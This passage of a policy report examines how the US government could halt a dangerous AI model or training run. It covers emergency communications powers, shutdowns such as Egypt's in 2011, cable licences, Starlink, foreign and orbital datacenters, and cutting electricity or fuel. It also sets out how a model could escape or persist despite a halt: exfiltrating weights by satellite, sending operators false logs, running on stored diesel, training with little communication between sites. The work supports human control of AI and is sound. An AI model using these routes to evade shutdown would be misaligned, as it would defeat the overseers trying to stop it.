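| What the president must proclaim | War, a threat of war, public peril, disaster or another national emergency, or a need to preserve neutrality | War or a threat of war involving the United States |
| When the power ends | No fixed limit | Six months after the war or threat ends, or earlier if Congress decides |
| What the president may do | Suspend regulations, close stations, remove equipment, or let a government department use or control them | The same |
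| Compensation | For government use or control | For government use or control |

The president must also judge the action to be necessary for national security or defence. A 2012 executive order lets the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy exercise the power once the president makes the proclamation.

Under the U.S. Code (2010), the president must determine just compensation for the "use or control" of a facility. An owner who thinks the amount is too low receives 75% of it and can sue for more. This section of the Code does not mention payment for closing a facility, so a company that the government shut down might have to claim under the Constitution instead, which forbids taking private property for public use without just compensation.

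The penalties are small by today's standards. A company that wilfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $5,000. Individuals face up to $1,000 and a year in prison, or up to $20,000 and 20 years if they intended to injure the United States or help a foreign country.

No president has used the wire power against the internet, and no court has decided whether it reaches a private datacenter network. The Act defines wire communication as sending writing, signs, signals, pictures or sounds over a wire, a cable or a similar connection, including the related equipment and services. That seems broad enough to cover fibre. The power also extends to "any facility or station for wire communication" and, unlike CALEA, has no exemption for private networks. On this reading, the president could order Google to close a cable between two of its own buildings, just as he could order a carrier to close one.

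A developer would reply that Congress was thinking of telephone and telegraph companies in 1942, and that a datacenter is for computation, even though it contains a lot of cable. Judges might agree if they are as sceptical of vast powers drawn from ambiguous laws as they were over the emergency tariffs.

The effect of an order would depend on which cables the law covered. If the law covered only the lines leaving the site, the president could cut off a model's users and stop its weights from leaving, but a training run inside the building would continue. If it also covered the cables between the chips, the president could stop the run by closing them, because the chips have to exchange results constantly.

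The requirement for war or a threat of war is probably a bigger obstacle. A model stolen by a hostile government might meet it, but one that escaped from an American company by accident probably would not, unless the president called its attacks a threat of war. Judges might leave that decision to the president, as they did in *Dakota Central*. The radio power would be easier to use, since an AI disaster could qualify as a public peril or a national emergency. But frontier models depend mainly on fibre, and closing radio stations would mostly affect people who reach the models through mobile phones or satellites.

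### Shutting down mobile service

After bombers attacked London's transport system in July 2005, officials in New York cut mobile service in four road tunnels, fearing that someone might use a phone to set off a bomb. They had not arranged this with the phone companies. The confusion led the federal government to adopt Standard Operating Procedure 303 in 2006.

Under this procedure, a state's homeland security adviser or the Department of Homeland Security can ask for a shutdown in an area as small as a single tunnel or as large as a whole city. The request goes to the National Coordinating Center for Communications, which is part of the department. Its staff ask the official a series of questions to determine whether the shutdown is necessary, and then notify the carriers in the area. They follow a similar process to restore service.

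Because one office authenticates every request, carriers do not have to recognise officials from fifty states. A shutdown order for AI would raise the same problem, since a datacenter's night manager who got a call from somebody claiming to be a federal official would need a quick way to check that the order was genuine.

The procedure does not settle who has legal authority to order a shutdown, and it is not a statute with penalties for carriers that refuse. The public knows little about how well it works. The department has kept most of the text secret, and in 2015 a federal appeals court accepted its argument that publication could endanger lives.

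Public agencies have also cut mobile service without the carriers' cooperation. In August 2011 San Francisco's transit system, BART, shut off service at several stations for about three hours to disrupt a planned protest. BART controlled the power to the underground equipment on which the carriers' service depended, so it could switch that off and tell the carriers afterwards.

### Egypt in 2011

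Shortly after midnight on January 28, 2011, during mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak, Egypt became unreachable from most of the internet. Internet providers announce routes that tell other networks how to reach them. Renesys, which monitored these announcements, saw Egypt's main providers withdraw theirs one after another over about 13 minutes. The gaps between withdrawals suggested that officials had telephoned each company in turn rather than using a single switch.

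Egypt's telecommunications law let the authorities order operators to suspend service. Vodafone, the British company that controlled one of the mobile networks, said it was obliged to comply. It added that the authorities could have closed the network themselves, and that restoring service would then have taken much longer.

The government could carry out its orders without the operators' help, so they had nothing to gain by refusing. That was probably a large part of why they complied so quickly. A developer that owns its power, cables and datacenters might expect officials to have more trouble acting without its help, so it would have less reason to comply at once.

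The small number of companies helped too. When Renesys later rated how easily governments could disconnect their countries, it considered the risk severe in 61 countries that had only one or two companies connecting them to foreign networks. It thought 32 countries with more than forty such companies, including the United States, would be very hard to disconnect. But one developer's private network is more like Egypt's internet than America's, because a single company can turn it off.

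Egypt's shutdown offers some support for the view that a halt is easier when there are few owners, but other factors may also have made it easier. Mubarak's government was authoritarian, and the state owned most of Telecom Egypt, which held about 45% of Vodafone's Egyptian business. Foreign investors in a democracy might have resisted for longer.

Even in Egypt the shutdown was incomplete. Noor, a smaller provider that served the stock exchange, stayed online until January 31. Some Egyptians used ordinary telephone lines to dial internet providers abroad. The government restored service on February 2, after five days, and Mubarak resigned nine days later.

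### From running a network to stopping a model

In April 1917, during the First World War, the US government ordered thousands of amateur radio operators off the air and made them take down their equipment. The Navy ran the stations it wanted to keep, and it carried commercial messages as well as official ones, according to the New York Herald's *Navy's Control of Radio a Big Factor in War* (1918). Most of the amateurs were hobbyists without the money or lawyers to fight the order, so their case is weak evidence of how a large company would respond.

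A network runs only if a large staff keeps working. In April 1919, while the government still controlled the telephones, operators in New England went on strike and cut off service across much of the region. Postmaster General Burleson had legal control of the exchanges, but he could not make the operators connect calls. The strike would have helped him only if he had wanted to shut the telephones down.

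If a datacenter's staff walk out, its chips keep working for as long as they have power, cooling and working software. A developer could therefore defy a halt by doing nothing, and the government would have to find someone willing and able to turn the machines off.

Halting a model would also cost the government more than most takeovers did. Commercial Cable accepted what its cables had earned under government control as sufficient compensation, but a halted model earns nothing. Replacing a month of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate would cost about $5.6 billion. A court might award much less, since Anthropic was making an operating loss, but the government would have no revenue from the model to fund a formula like AT&T's dividend guarantee.

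Cutting a network also leaves its computers running. When Egypt went offline, a server in Cairo could still carry out any task that did not need a foreign connection. Communications powers are therefore better suited to keeping a model from spreading than to stopping it from running. They could halt a training run only if its chips had to communicate over cables the government could shut off. A run spread across several distant datacenters would be the most exposed, because cutting the fibre between them, whoever owned it, would stop them from working together.

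## Cables, satellites and sites abroad today

Cutting a datacenter's outside connections stops customers from using the models there, but the company can often redirect them to another site. To take a widely used service offline, a government would have to disconnect every datacenter that runs it. A training run on a single campus needs no outside cable, and cutting the connection could make the run harder to stop if the developer's engineers control it remotely. Officials would do better to have the engineers stop the run before cutting the connection.

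How vulnerable a run spread over several campuses is depends on how its sites use the fibre between them.

### Campuses joined by private fibre

Microsoft has built a network for runs of this kind. It links Fairwater datacenters in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles and five states apart, into a unified system, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*. The Atlanta site opened in October 2025, and Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a direct connection between the two. TechInformed reports that OpenAI and Microsoft's own AI teams use the network.

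Microsoft added more than 120,000 fibre miles across the United States in a year, according to its *Infinite scale* (2025). The telecoms industry usually counts each strand in a cable separately, so the routes are probably much shorter.

The simplest way to train a model across two sites is to put a full copy at each. Each site processes different training data and calculates how the weights should change. The sites then exchange their results, average them and make the same change to both copies. They repeat this many thousands of times, and the chips sit idle if the exchange takes too long.

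If a model has a trillion weights and the correction to each weight takes two bytes, each site has to send the other 2 terabytes per exchange. Doing this every 20 seconds requires a connection of about 800 gigabits per second in each direction. Few organisations can rent that much capacity at short notice, so cutting the private fibre would quickly stop the two sites from working together.

Cutting the fibre between two sites wouldn't necessarily stop the training. If each site had a complete copy of the model, the developer could continue at one of them at about half the speed. The cut would do more damage if one copy were split between the sites, since neither would then have the whole model. Even then, the developer could rearrange the job and restart it from a checkpoint.

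Officials could order a carrier such as Lumen to switch off any fibre Microsoft leases from it, but not fibre Microsoft owns.

### Training with less communication

Developers can also reduce how often the sites need to communicate. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, in which each group of chips trains on its own for hundreds of steps before sharing its results. In their tests on small models, it worked about as well as training with constant communication while exchanging 500 times less data.

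If the same saving held for the trillion-weight model, the sites would exchange results about every 2 hours and 47 minutes and need 1.6 gigabits per second on average, which an ordinary carrier could easily supply. A developer that lost its private fibre could rent a replacement, and the run would continue for hours before the sites needed it.

The bandwidth a run needs affects which companies matter for a halt. A run that needs hundreds of gigabits per second depends on a few very large links, which the developer may own. A run that needs less than two gigabits per second can use many carriers, so the government would have more intermediaries to approach but also more routes to close.

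It also makes secret training across many small sites more practical. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored groups of chips or lowering the size limit for such groups, although the second would make tracking harder and more intrusive. He warns that a competent adversary might hide its data transfers from internet providers, and governments might then have to use their intelligence agencies.

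### Licences for undersea cables

The US government has much more control over a private cable that crosses the ocean than over one between Wisconsin and Atlanta. A cable between the United States and a foreign country needs a landing licence under the 1921 Act that followed the dispute off Miami. Fibre between two American datacenters needs no equivalent federal licence. The president's emergency power under section 706 might cover that fibre, but only during war or a threat of war.

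The FCC issues these licences. According to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, any company that owns or controls at least 5% of a cable and uses its American landing points must have one. A developer that only leases capacity from the owner generally doesn't need a licence, unless it runs its own equipment at the end of the cable. The government is therefore in a stronger position when a developer owns the cable, because the developer is then a licensee.

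The Justice, Homeland Security and Defense departments review applications for undersea cable licenses through a committee known as Team Telecom. The committee can make even Google and Meta change their plans. The companies wanted their Pacific Light cable to connect the United States to Hong Kong, Taiwan and the Philippines. In June 2020 the committee recommended against the Hong Kong connection because of the risk of Chinese spying. Google and Meta withdrew the application and submitted a new one without Hong Kong, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Team Telecom Recommends FCC Grant Google and Meta Licenses for Undersea Cable*.

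They also had to sign security agreements. The U.S. Department of Justice's *National Security Agreement* with Google contains several conditions that would be useful for halting AI:

- Google must be able to interrupt traffic to and from the United States on the cable, in whole or in part, within 24 hours of notice.
- A security officer who is a US citizen must set up a channel through which the government can reach the company at any hour.
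- Google must give the government a detailed map of the network, including the locations of datacenters and connections to other networks.
- The government must approve anyone who has unescorted access to the American end of the cable, except in some emergencies.

Meta's subsidiary must also be able to interrupt traffic, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

The agreement requires Google to keep the ability to shut down its own infrastructure, which is closer to what a government would need from an AI developer than a carrier's duty to tap its customers' phones. Google accepted this because it needed a licence to use the cable. But Google's own staff would disconnect the cable, so the agreement doesn't let officials do it themselves if the company refuses. They could start proceedings to revoke the licence, but the 1921 Act requires notice and a hearing first. The FCC's *Review of Submarine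 Cable Landing License Rules and Procedures* (2025) allows a written hearing, which might save time, but the FCC also needs the State Department's approval to revoke a licence.

Twenty-four hours is also too long a delay to contain a model. A connection of 93 megabits per second could carry a terabyte in that time, and an undersea cable carries many thousands of times more. Closing one cable would also leave Google many other routes. The switch would be more useful for ending a training run that relied on sites on two continents, because a developer would need time to replace that much capacity.

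Later agreements also work through cable owners. The FCC's *Accelerating Submarine Cable Deployment* (2026), a draft of its latest cable rules, cites a December 2024 agreement covering Google and Meta. The owners must suspend another company's access to the cable or disconnect its equipment when the government requires it, if that company has broken its security obligations and not corrected the problem. The government could use a similar condition to make Google cut off a rival developer, but it would be less useful against Google itself.

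The FCC's final rules, released on June 30, 2026, extend licensing to companies that own or operate the terminal equipment that sends and receives a cable's signals. Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Establishes New Submarine Cable Licensing Requirements, Seeks Comment on Additional Measures* notes that some of this equipment is in datacenters further inland. An FCC licence could therefore cover part of a developer's datacenter, but not the chips that run its models.

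The same rules may give the government fewer chances to negotiate conditions. FCC officials previously sent every application to Team Telecom. Under the new rules, an applicant that meets ten security standards is presumed exempt from this review, and Team Telecom may object only in "narrow and compelling circumstances". An applicant can meet the first standard by holding a recent licence that already depends on a security agreement, as Google and Meta do. The ten standards that Greenberg Traurig lists don't expressly include a duty to interrupt traffic within 24 hours. Several sections of the rules don't yet have a start date, according to GAO, Congress's auditor.

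Nearly all these conditions concern foreign spying, so the government would have to write new ones for AI, and it might face objections. Salgado, in *Undersea Cables, Hyperscalers, and National Security*, wants Team Telecom to stop using cable applications to impose conditions unrelated to the cables. Salgado used to work for Google, which has an obvious interest in lighter conditions, but the concern is reasonable. A condition about stopping a training run in Iowa probably doesn't belong in a cable licence, though one about disconnecting a cable clearly does.

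### Starlink in Brazil, India and Ukraine

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, is the clearest example of a large network with a single owner. SpaceX builds the satellites, launches them on its own rockets and sells the connections. Governments have still found ways to control Starlink in places where SpaceX wants to do business.

In August 2024 Alexandre de Moraes, a judge on Brazil's Supreme Court, was trying to collect fines from X, Elon Musk's social network, which had refused to block certain accounts and had closed its Brazilian office. Moraes froze Starlink's Brazilian bank accounts, treating the two companies as one group under Musk's control. He then ordered internet providers to block X. Starlink told the telecoms regulator it would not comply until its accounts were unfrozen. After officials warned that it could lose its licence, Starlink gave in on September 3, four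 days after the order. Moraes later took about $3.3 million from the two companies to pay the fines and released their accounts.

This supports the argument that property makes a company easier to control. X had little left in Brazil for the court to take, but Starlink had customers, money, a licence and ground stations. X and SpaceX were separate companies then, and Starlink's lawyers objected to paying for another firm's conduct. SpaceX has since acquired xAI, which had bought X, so a government that wanted to stop one of SpaceX's AI models could put pressure on Starlink without having to link two companies. But Moraes was asking Starlink to block one website, and SpaceX might resist for longer if a government wanted it to shut down its leading model.

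India set its conditions before it let Starlink operate. In 2021 it made the company stop taking advance orders because Starlink had no licence. In May 2025 the telecoms ministry added security conditions for satellite operators, and Starlink received its licence the next month. Operators must send Indian users' traffic through ground stations in India, allow lawful interception, and be able to cut off a person or an area during hostilities. Starlink's satellites can pass data to each other by laser and bring it down in another country, so without the ground station requirement Indian officials would have no equipment within reach to disconnect.

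Both governments could offer Starlink something it wanted, while Iran had much less to offer. Iran banned the service, but people connected through smuggled terminals, and the authorities had to look for dishes and jam signals.

SpaceX itself made some of the most important decisions about Starlink coverage in Ukraine, whose army relied on the service after Russia's invasion in 2022. That year Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Crimea for a drone attack on Russian ships. Press reports in 2025 alleged that he had also ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of southern and eastern Ukraine during a Ukrainian offensive. SpaceX called the reports inaccurate. In 2023 the US Defense Department signed a contract for Starlink service in Ukraine, which gave the American government a more formal role.

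Ukraine's experience shows that a single owner can choose where a large network works, so if SpaceX cooperates, a halt could be precise and quick. Ukraine could not overrule the company because it had no other network to do the same job and SpaceX's leaders were in the United States. The American government has much more power over them.

A developer could still send out its weights by satellite if officials cut the fibre to a datacenter. A dish that uploads 25 megabits per second would take almost four days to send a terabyte. A hundred such dishes could do it in under an hour if the satellites overhead had enough capacity. Officials would therefore need to search the roof for dishes as well as disconnect the cables.

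### Datacenters in other countries

When an American company owns a datacenter abroad, both the host country and the United States have some power over it. The host country can enter the building or cut off its electricity. The United States can give orders to the parent company, whose engineers can probably stop the machines remotely.

American courts spent more than four years on a similar question about data stored abroad. In 2013 prosecutors obtained a warrant for a customer's emails, which Microsoft stored in Ireland. Microsoft refused to hand them over, arguing that the warrant did not apply there, and an appeals court agreed in 2016. Congress settled the question in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires American providers to produce data they control wherever they store it. The Act does not let officials shut down a model, but Congress could pass a similar law that extends a shutdown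 order to every site a developer controls, including those abroad.

American ownership of datacenters abroad would make it easier for the American government to halt AI there. It can order Microsoft to stop a model at a datacenter that Microsoft owns in Ireland. If an Irish company owned the site and rented it to a Chinese developer, Washington would have no American company to order and would probably need Ireland's help.

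The host government, by contrast, can close the site and stop the work there. But it may still be unable to halt the model, because the developer's staff, other copies of the weights and perhaps the passwords are all in another country.

Many projects mix the two kinds of ownership. At Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi, the Emirati company G42 planned to build a 1 GW datacenter for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. The United States has authority over OpenAI and Oracle, which are American, and the Emirates over G42 and the site. The American government also has power over such projects through their chips, which come from American companies and need export licences.

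### The November 2026 rule on remote use of chips

Since November 19, 2026, those licences have depended partly on who uses a datacenter's chips over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is a Commerce Department rule aimed mainly at Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. Anyone exporting advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a datacenter that supplies a significant amount of computing to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use.

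The rule narrows but does not abandon the department's old position that remote use is not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The measure combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That many H100s would need almost 20 years to complete a run of 10^26 operations, based on figures from Heim and colleagues, so the rule covers customers far smaller than a frontier developer. A customer just below the threshold could still run about 30 copies of Kimi K3, assuming each copy needs 24 H100s.

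Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a feature that would also be useful in a law on halting AI. The rule's threshold applies to the total across "linked data centers", which share resources and balance their workloads as one system, so a company cannot avoid the rule by dividing the work between them. A law that limited training runs would need a similar definition to deal with campuses such as Microsoft's.

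Second, the rule still applies after the chips are delivered. If a datacenter in Malaysia begins supplying a Chinese company above the threshold, its owner or operator may need a licence even if the original sale was legal. The department is claiming authority over how foreign companies use machines they already own. Morrison Foerster calls some of the department's claims about earlier deployments "contestable".

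The department can't easily enforce this by switching anything off. Datacenters that were already supplying such customers have until February 17, 2027, a period of 90 days, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat gives a company that needs more American chips every year a strong reason to comply, but one that already has all the chips it needs could keep them running, at least until they failed or its own government intervened.

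The rule also depends on the customer's nationality, not on what the model can do, so a dangerous American model on the same chips in Malaysia would not trigger it. For five countries where the department sees a higher risk of chips being diverted (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil), the rule introduces a general licence requirement but exempts companies with American headquarters or an American parent if the exporter files reports. Officials therefore have more chances to impose conditions on a foreign owner there than on an American one. They can still give orders to the American owner at home, but they would have to find a law that lets them order a halt.

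The rule also formally removes the unenforced export classification for model weights. To keep a particular model in the United States, officials would need some other legal basis, such as another letter like the one Lutnick sent to Anthropic.

### Datacenters in orbit

Several companies plan to put datacenters in orbit and power them with sunlight. The start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025. Google plans to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027 with Planet, a satellite company. In January 2026, SpaceX asked the FCC for permission to operate up to a million satellites for computing.

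No country owns the outer space above its territory. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, and governments must authorise and supervise what their companies do in space. If SpaceX registered its satellites in the United States, the American government would have legal authority over them wherever they were, and would not share that authority with a host country.

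| Site | Who can physically reach the machines | What the US government could use |
|---|---|---|
| American-owned datacenter abroad | The owner and the host country | Orders to the parent company |
| Foreign-owned datacenter with American chips | The owner and the host country | Export licences and the threat of no more chips |
| Satellite registered in the United States | Practically nobody | Orders to the owner, radio and launch licences |
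| Satellite registered elsewhere | Practically nobody | Access to American launch sites, ground stations and customers |

Licences would again be the government's best opportunity to impose conditions. Private American satellite operators need the FCC's permission to use radio, and the FCC has long required satellites to have a reliable way to stop transmitting. The FCC could try to require a way to stop the satellites' computers too, although a company might argue that this exceeds the agency's authority over radio. The FCC does not license laser links, which SpaceX and Google both plan to use between satellites, but operators generally still need radio to control the satellites from the ground.

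Ownership could also weaken the state most in orbit. SpaceX would own the models, chips, solar panels, satellites and network, and it could launch them on its own rockets. If it refused an order, officials could not have a utility cut the power or send people into the datacenter. They could arrest its executives or take over the control centre, but they would need the right commands and people who knew how to use them. Jamming the radio signals or closing the ground stations could cut off customers and make it harder to retrieve a model's weights, but the satellites would still have power, and a training run that already had its data on board could continue.

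## Whether a government can cut the power

American utilities have the equipment to disconnect a large datacenter, but officials have no clear legal power to make them do it quickly in response to an AI model's behavior. Many datacenters could also keep running on their own generators for days, and some new ones will have no grid connection to cut.

### What the Brown University paper found

Colgan and colleagues concluded that if the US government had to stop an escaped AI system tomorrow by cutting its electricity, neither federal nor state officials could do so both quickly and legally. If the companies involved refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court, and cutting the power from the grid would be "at best a weak backstop".

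They identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail. For instance, officials might not be able to find the agent's hardware, or backup power might keep it running. Several legal and institutional uncertainties could also delay the order. In their scenario, the agent sends its operator false logs, so officials might not learn for weeks that there was anything to find.

The paper does not cover frontier training runs, whose hardware would be much easier to find. But the legal and electrical problems would remain even at a site as conspicuous as Colossus 2.

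Colgan and colleagues also criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop an AI system and neglecting how to carry out that decision. The AI Kill Switch Act is open to this criticism, since it would let the Department of Homeland Security give orders to the company running a model but not to the company's electricity supplier.

Their paper is a diagnosis. It does not propose a new law, and it covers only American authority over sites in the United States.

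### When a utility may disconnect a customer

Utilities regularly cut off customers who don't pay. In a severe shortage, grid operators also cut off paying customers, a practice called load shedding, to prevent a wider blackout. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards, requires operators to have plans for manual load shedding. A very large datacenter usually has its own substation, so its utility could disconnect it without blacking out the neighbours.

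Officials would have difficulty finding a lawful reason to cut a datacenter's power. Utilities must provide service on terms that are "just, reasonable, and not unduly discriminatory", and Wiseman and McHale (2026) argue that datacenters' demands are already testing that standard. A utility could expect a lawsuit if it disconnected a paying customer because an official objected to the customer's software. Heatmap adds that electricity law does not account for a computing facility harming people thousands of miles away in a way that requires an immediate response.

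The law allows fast disconnection when the danger is at the building. The International Fire Code, which most states have adopted in some form, lets a fire official have a building's utilities disconnected to eliminate an immediate hazard. A fire chief could use this if a datacenter's batteries were burning. Using it to stop a cyberattack on hospitals in another state would require a very broad reading of the code.

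Section 215A of the Federal Power Act might let the federal government cut a datacenter's power in a narrow set of cases. If the president declares a grid security emergency, the Secretary of Energy can order measures to protect the grid, without a hearing, for up to 15 days at a time. A malicious act through electronic communications can qualify as an emergency if it threatens equipment the grid depends on. The agent in the Brown scenario has access to utilities, so the Secretary might be able to order its datacenter's power supplier to disconnect the datacenter. But officials would have to show a danger to the grid, and lawyers could dispute whether a program acting on its own can be malicious. An agent that only stole money would not qualify, and neither would a training run.

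### Section 202(c) and the orders of 2026

The Energy Department's main emergency power comes from section 202(c) of the same act. When the Secretary finds an emergency, such as a sudden increase in demand or a shortage of electricity, he can require "such generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission of electric energy" as will best meet the emergency. These are all ways of supplying electricity, and the section does not mention ordering anyone to stop.

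Energy Secretary Chris Wright used this power several times in 2026 to move datacenters off the grid. In January, before Winter Storm Fern, he asked grid operators to be ready to use their customers' backup generators. The Department of Energy estimated that the country had more than 35 GW of unused backup generation, according to Click2Houston's *US Department of Energy issues emergency order for backup resources* (2026). On January 24 Wright issued an order for Texas, described in the department's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). Two days later he issued orders for Duke Energy, a utility in the Carolinas, and for PJM, which runs the grid in all or parts of thirteen states from Illinois to New Jersey.

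The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-06* let PJM direct backup generators at datacenters and other large industrial and commercial sites to run as a last resort before cutting off ordinary customers. The order exempted generators serving hospitals, emergency call centres, air traffic control, water treatment and similar needs.

The Department of Energy can issue such an order within a day. On May 17, in unusually hot weather, PJM asked for permission to make datacenters use their own generators "rather than grid power", and Wright granted it on May 18 (*Order No. 202-26-23*, 2026). He issued another order for East Coast datacenters during a July heatwave (Hale, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*, 2026) and one for the mid-Atlantic grid in October (Combs, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*, 2026). The January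 orders took effect immediately, and objections did not delay them. The department agreed to rehear them only on February 4 (*Order Granting Rehearing*, 2026).

These orders are the closest American precedent for a government taking datacenters off the grid in an emergency, and they show that it can decide quickly. But they gave grid operators permission to call on the generators, and don't prove that any datacenter switched over. They were also meant to keep the datacenters running, so a dangerous model at a site that complied would have kept running on diesel instead of grid power.

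Wright's department has interpreted "emergency" broadly. In 2025 it used section 202(c) to stop a Michigan coal plant from retiring, and kept renewing the order. A Secretary who wanted to halt an AI system might point out that the January PJM order cited "other causes" of the emergency as well as shortages. He would still need to explain how a power to require electricity supply lets him forbid it. He would have the best chance if an AI attack had damaged power plants and caused a real shortage, because disconnecting a large datacenter would then help relieve it.

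### Texas makes new datacenters disconnectable

Texas has gone further than the federal government. Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, applies to customers that draw at least 75 MW at one site. Those that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets their utility cut them off when the grid operator, ERCOT, has to shed load. Some reporters called this a kill switch for datacenters. Before it has to shed load, ERCOT can also direct large customers with backup generators to use them or to reduce their demand.

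The law solves part of the problem that Colgan and colleagues say other proposals neglect. It requires sites to have the technical means of disconnection before they open, and it makes clear who can use them. But its trigger is a shortage of electricity, so ERCOT could not disconnect a site to stop a model from attacking hospitals when power was plentiful. The Texas legislature could add a second trigger without requiring much new equipment.

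Most datacenters elsewhere don't face a rule like this. In October 2026 federal regulators rejected a plan that would have made datacenters bear more of the burden of shortages (Kyrylenko, *Federal Regulators Block Data-center Power Restrictions as Grid Faces Blackout Emergency*, 2026). The Energy Department wanted PJM to make large new customers pay for the generation and infrastructure they need (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers*, 2026). That would determine who pays for a power plant, but it wouldn't give anyone a new reason to turn a customer off.

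Senate Bill 6's disconnection rule also applies only to sites on the grid. Pomerantz (2026) reports in *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* that Amazon is developing a 7.6 GW gas-powered datacenter in West Texas with no grid connection, and that Microsoft and Chevron are developing another of about 2 GW some 30 miles away. ERCOT will not be able to cut the power to either site.

### When Virginia's datacenters left the grid

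Northern Virginia has more datacenters than anywhere else in the world, and twice in recent years many of them have switched to their own power at once. NERC investigated the first case. On the evening of July 10, 2024, lightning-protection equipment failed on a high-voltage line. The line's automatic controls tried repeatedly to restore it, which caused six brief drops in voltage within 82 seconds.

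Datacenters have batteries that take over during such drops. Many of the sites had controls that counted the drops and, after three in a minute, moved the whole building to backup power and kept it there. This removed about 1,500 MW of demand from the grid. The grid was still available, but staff had to reconnect the datacenters by hand, which took hours.

The second case, in summer 2026, was twice as large. Datacenters shed 3 GW of load from the PJM grid within seconds, according to *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026). Savalia expects mandatory rules on how datacenters behave during such disturbances. In *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds*, Owens (2026) wants regulators to pay more attention to how datacenters operate, not just to what they cost.

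Colgan and colleagues treat the two events as evidence that a datacenter can survive losing its grid connection. The events are good evidence that the switch to backup works, even at many sites at once. They are weaker evidence about a deliberate cut lasting weeks, because the datacenters could return to the grid and nobody was trying to stop fuel deliveries.

Some AI datacenters could not switch to backup power. Microsoft wrote in *Infinite scale* that grid power at its Atlanta site was reliable enough to do without on-site generation and backup batteries for its AI chips. If the utility cut off that site, the chips would stop at once. Developers have less reason to pay for backup at a site used mainly for training than at one that hosts hospital records, because interrupting a training run wastes time and money, while losing access to the records can kill patients. A grid cut may therefore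 work better against some of the largest training sites than against the ordinary datacenter in the Brown scenario.

### How long the fuel would last

A datacenter that draws 1 gigawatt, including cooling, uses 24 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity a day. If its generators turn 40% of the energy in their fuel into electricity, they must burn fuel containing 60 GWh a day. That is about 197 million cubic feet of natural gas, roughly what a million American homes use on an average day. At 55% efficiency, the generators would need about 143 million cubic feet.

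Diesel generators with the same 40% efficiency would burn about 62,000 gallons an hour, or 1.5 million gallons a day.

| Fuel | Use at 1 GW | Normal resupply | Example of a stored supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | 197 million cubic feet a day | Continuous, by pipeline | 1 billion cubic feet, stored as a liquid, lasts 5 days |
| Diesel | 62,000 gallons an hour | About 8 tanker trucks an hour | 3 million gallons lasts 2 days |
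| Nuclear fuel | Part of the reactor's core | Every 18 to 24 months | Fuel already in the reactor lasts until the next refuelling |

Datacenters with diesel backup commonly store enough fuel for one or two days. After that, a 1 GW site would need a tanker truck of diesel about every eight minutes. Police could stop the trucks at the gate if officials had legal grounds to do so.

But the operator could make the fuel last much longer by turning off most of the chips. 60,000 H100 chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days and would use roughly 100 MW, including cooling. Two days of diesel for the whole site would power them for 20 days, so a developer could cut off its other customers and finish the last 20 days of the run. A large site has hundreds of generators, so the operator could run just enough of them to power those chips.

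Running a finished model takes even less power. One server with eight chips, enough to run a copy of Kimi K3, uses around 15 kilowatts with cooling. The same 3 million gallons of diesel could power it for more than 300 years, though the fuel would spoil long before then. Waiting for the fuel to run out could end a large service within days, but it is not a practical way to stop a single copy whose operator wants to keep it running.

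### From the utility to the pipeline

A datacenter that generates its own power from gas still depends on a pipeline. Gas is bulky and few datacenters store much of it. If a pipeline company closed the valve on a dedicated 20-mile branch line two feet wide, the gas left in the pipe might power a 1 GW site for another hour or two. Replacing the pipeline's supply with liquefied gas would take about 240 truck deliveries a day.

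A government might therefore be able to act through the pipeline company, even if the developer owns its models, chips, buildings and turbines. A site with its own gas plant could keep running for longer if it also had a full stock of diesel. If it kept its grid connection as well, officials would have to cut off both the gas and the grid.

Gas law presents much the same problem as electricity law. Under the Natural Gas Policy Act of 1978, the president can declare an emergency and redirect gas to homes, hospitals and other high-priority users, but only during a severe shortage. The federal pipeline safety agency can issue emergency orders about imminent hazards from pipelines. Neither power covers the danger from an AI model whose datacenter runs on gas.

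Officials may also have to go through a state government rather than the federal one. Federal regulators oversee pipelines that cross state lines, but the Railroad Commission of Texas, the state's oil and gas regulator, has most of the authority over pipelines entirely within Texas. Gas from the Permian Basin in West Texas could reach Amazon's planned datacenter without leaving the state. Microsoft's partner Chevron is a major gas producer in the basin, so it might supply both the gas and the electricity. Officials could still order Chevron, as a separate company, to cut off supply, but it would lose a large customer by complying.

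States can also regulate on-site generators through air permits. In September 2026 New Jersey fined a DataOne datacenter $1.1 million after a drone revealed 62 gas generators without permits (Hale, 2026, *New Jersey hits data center with 'record' $1.1m fine*). That is about $18,000 per generator, too little to make a frontier developer stop a training run. The case better illustrates how on-site power can escape official notice. A utility knows how much electricity it sells to a datacenter, but New Jersey's regulators had no permits on file for these generators.

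### Reactors that run for two years

Cutting off fuel would be almost useless against a datacenter with its own nuclear reactor. Most American reactors refuel every 18 to 24 months, so one that had just refuelled could power several consecutive training runs as long as GPT-4's before needing more fuel.

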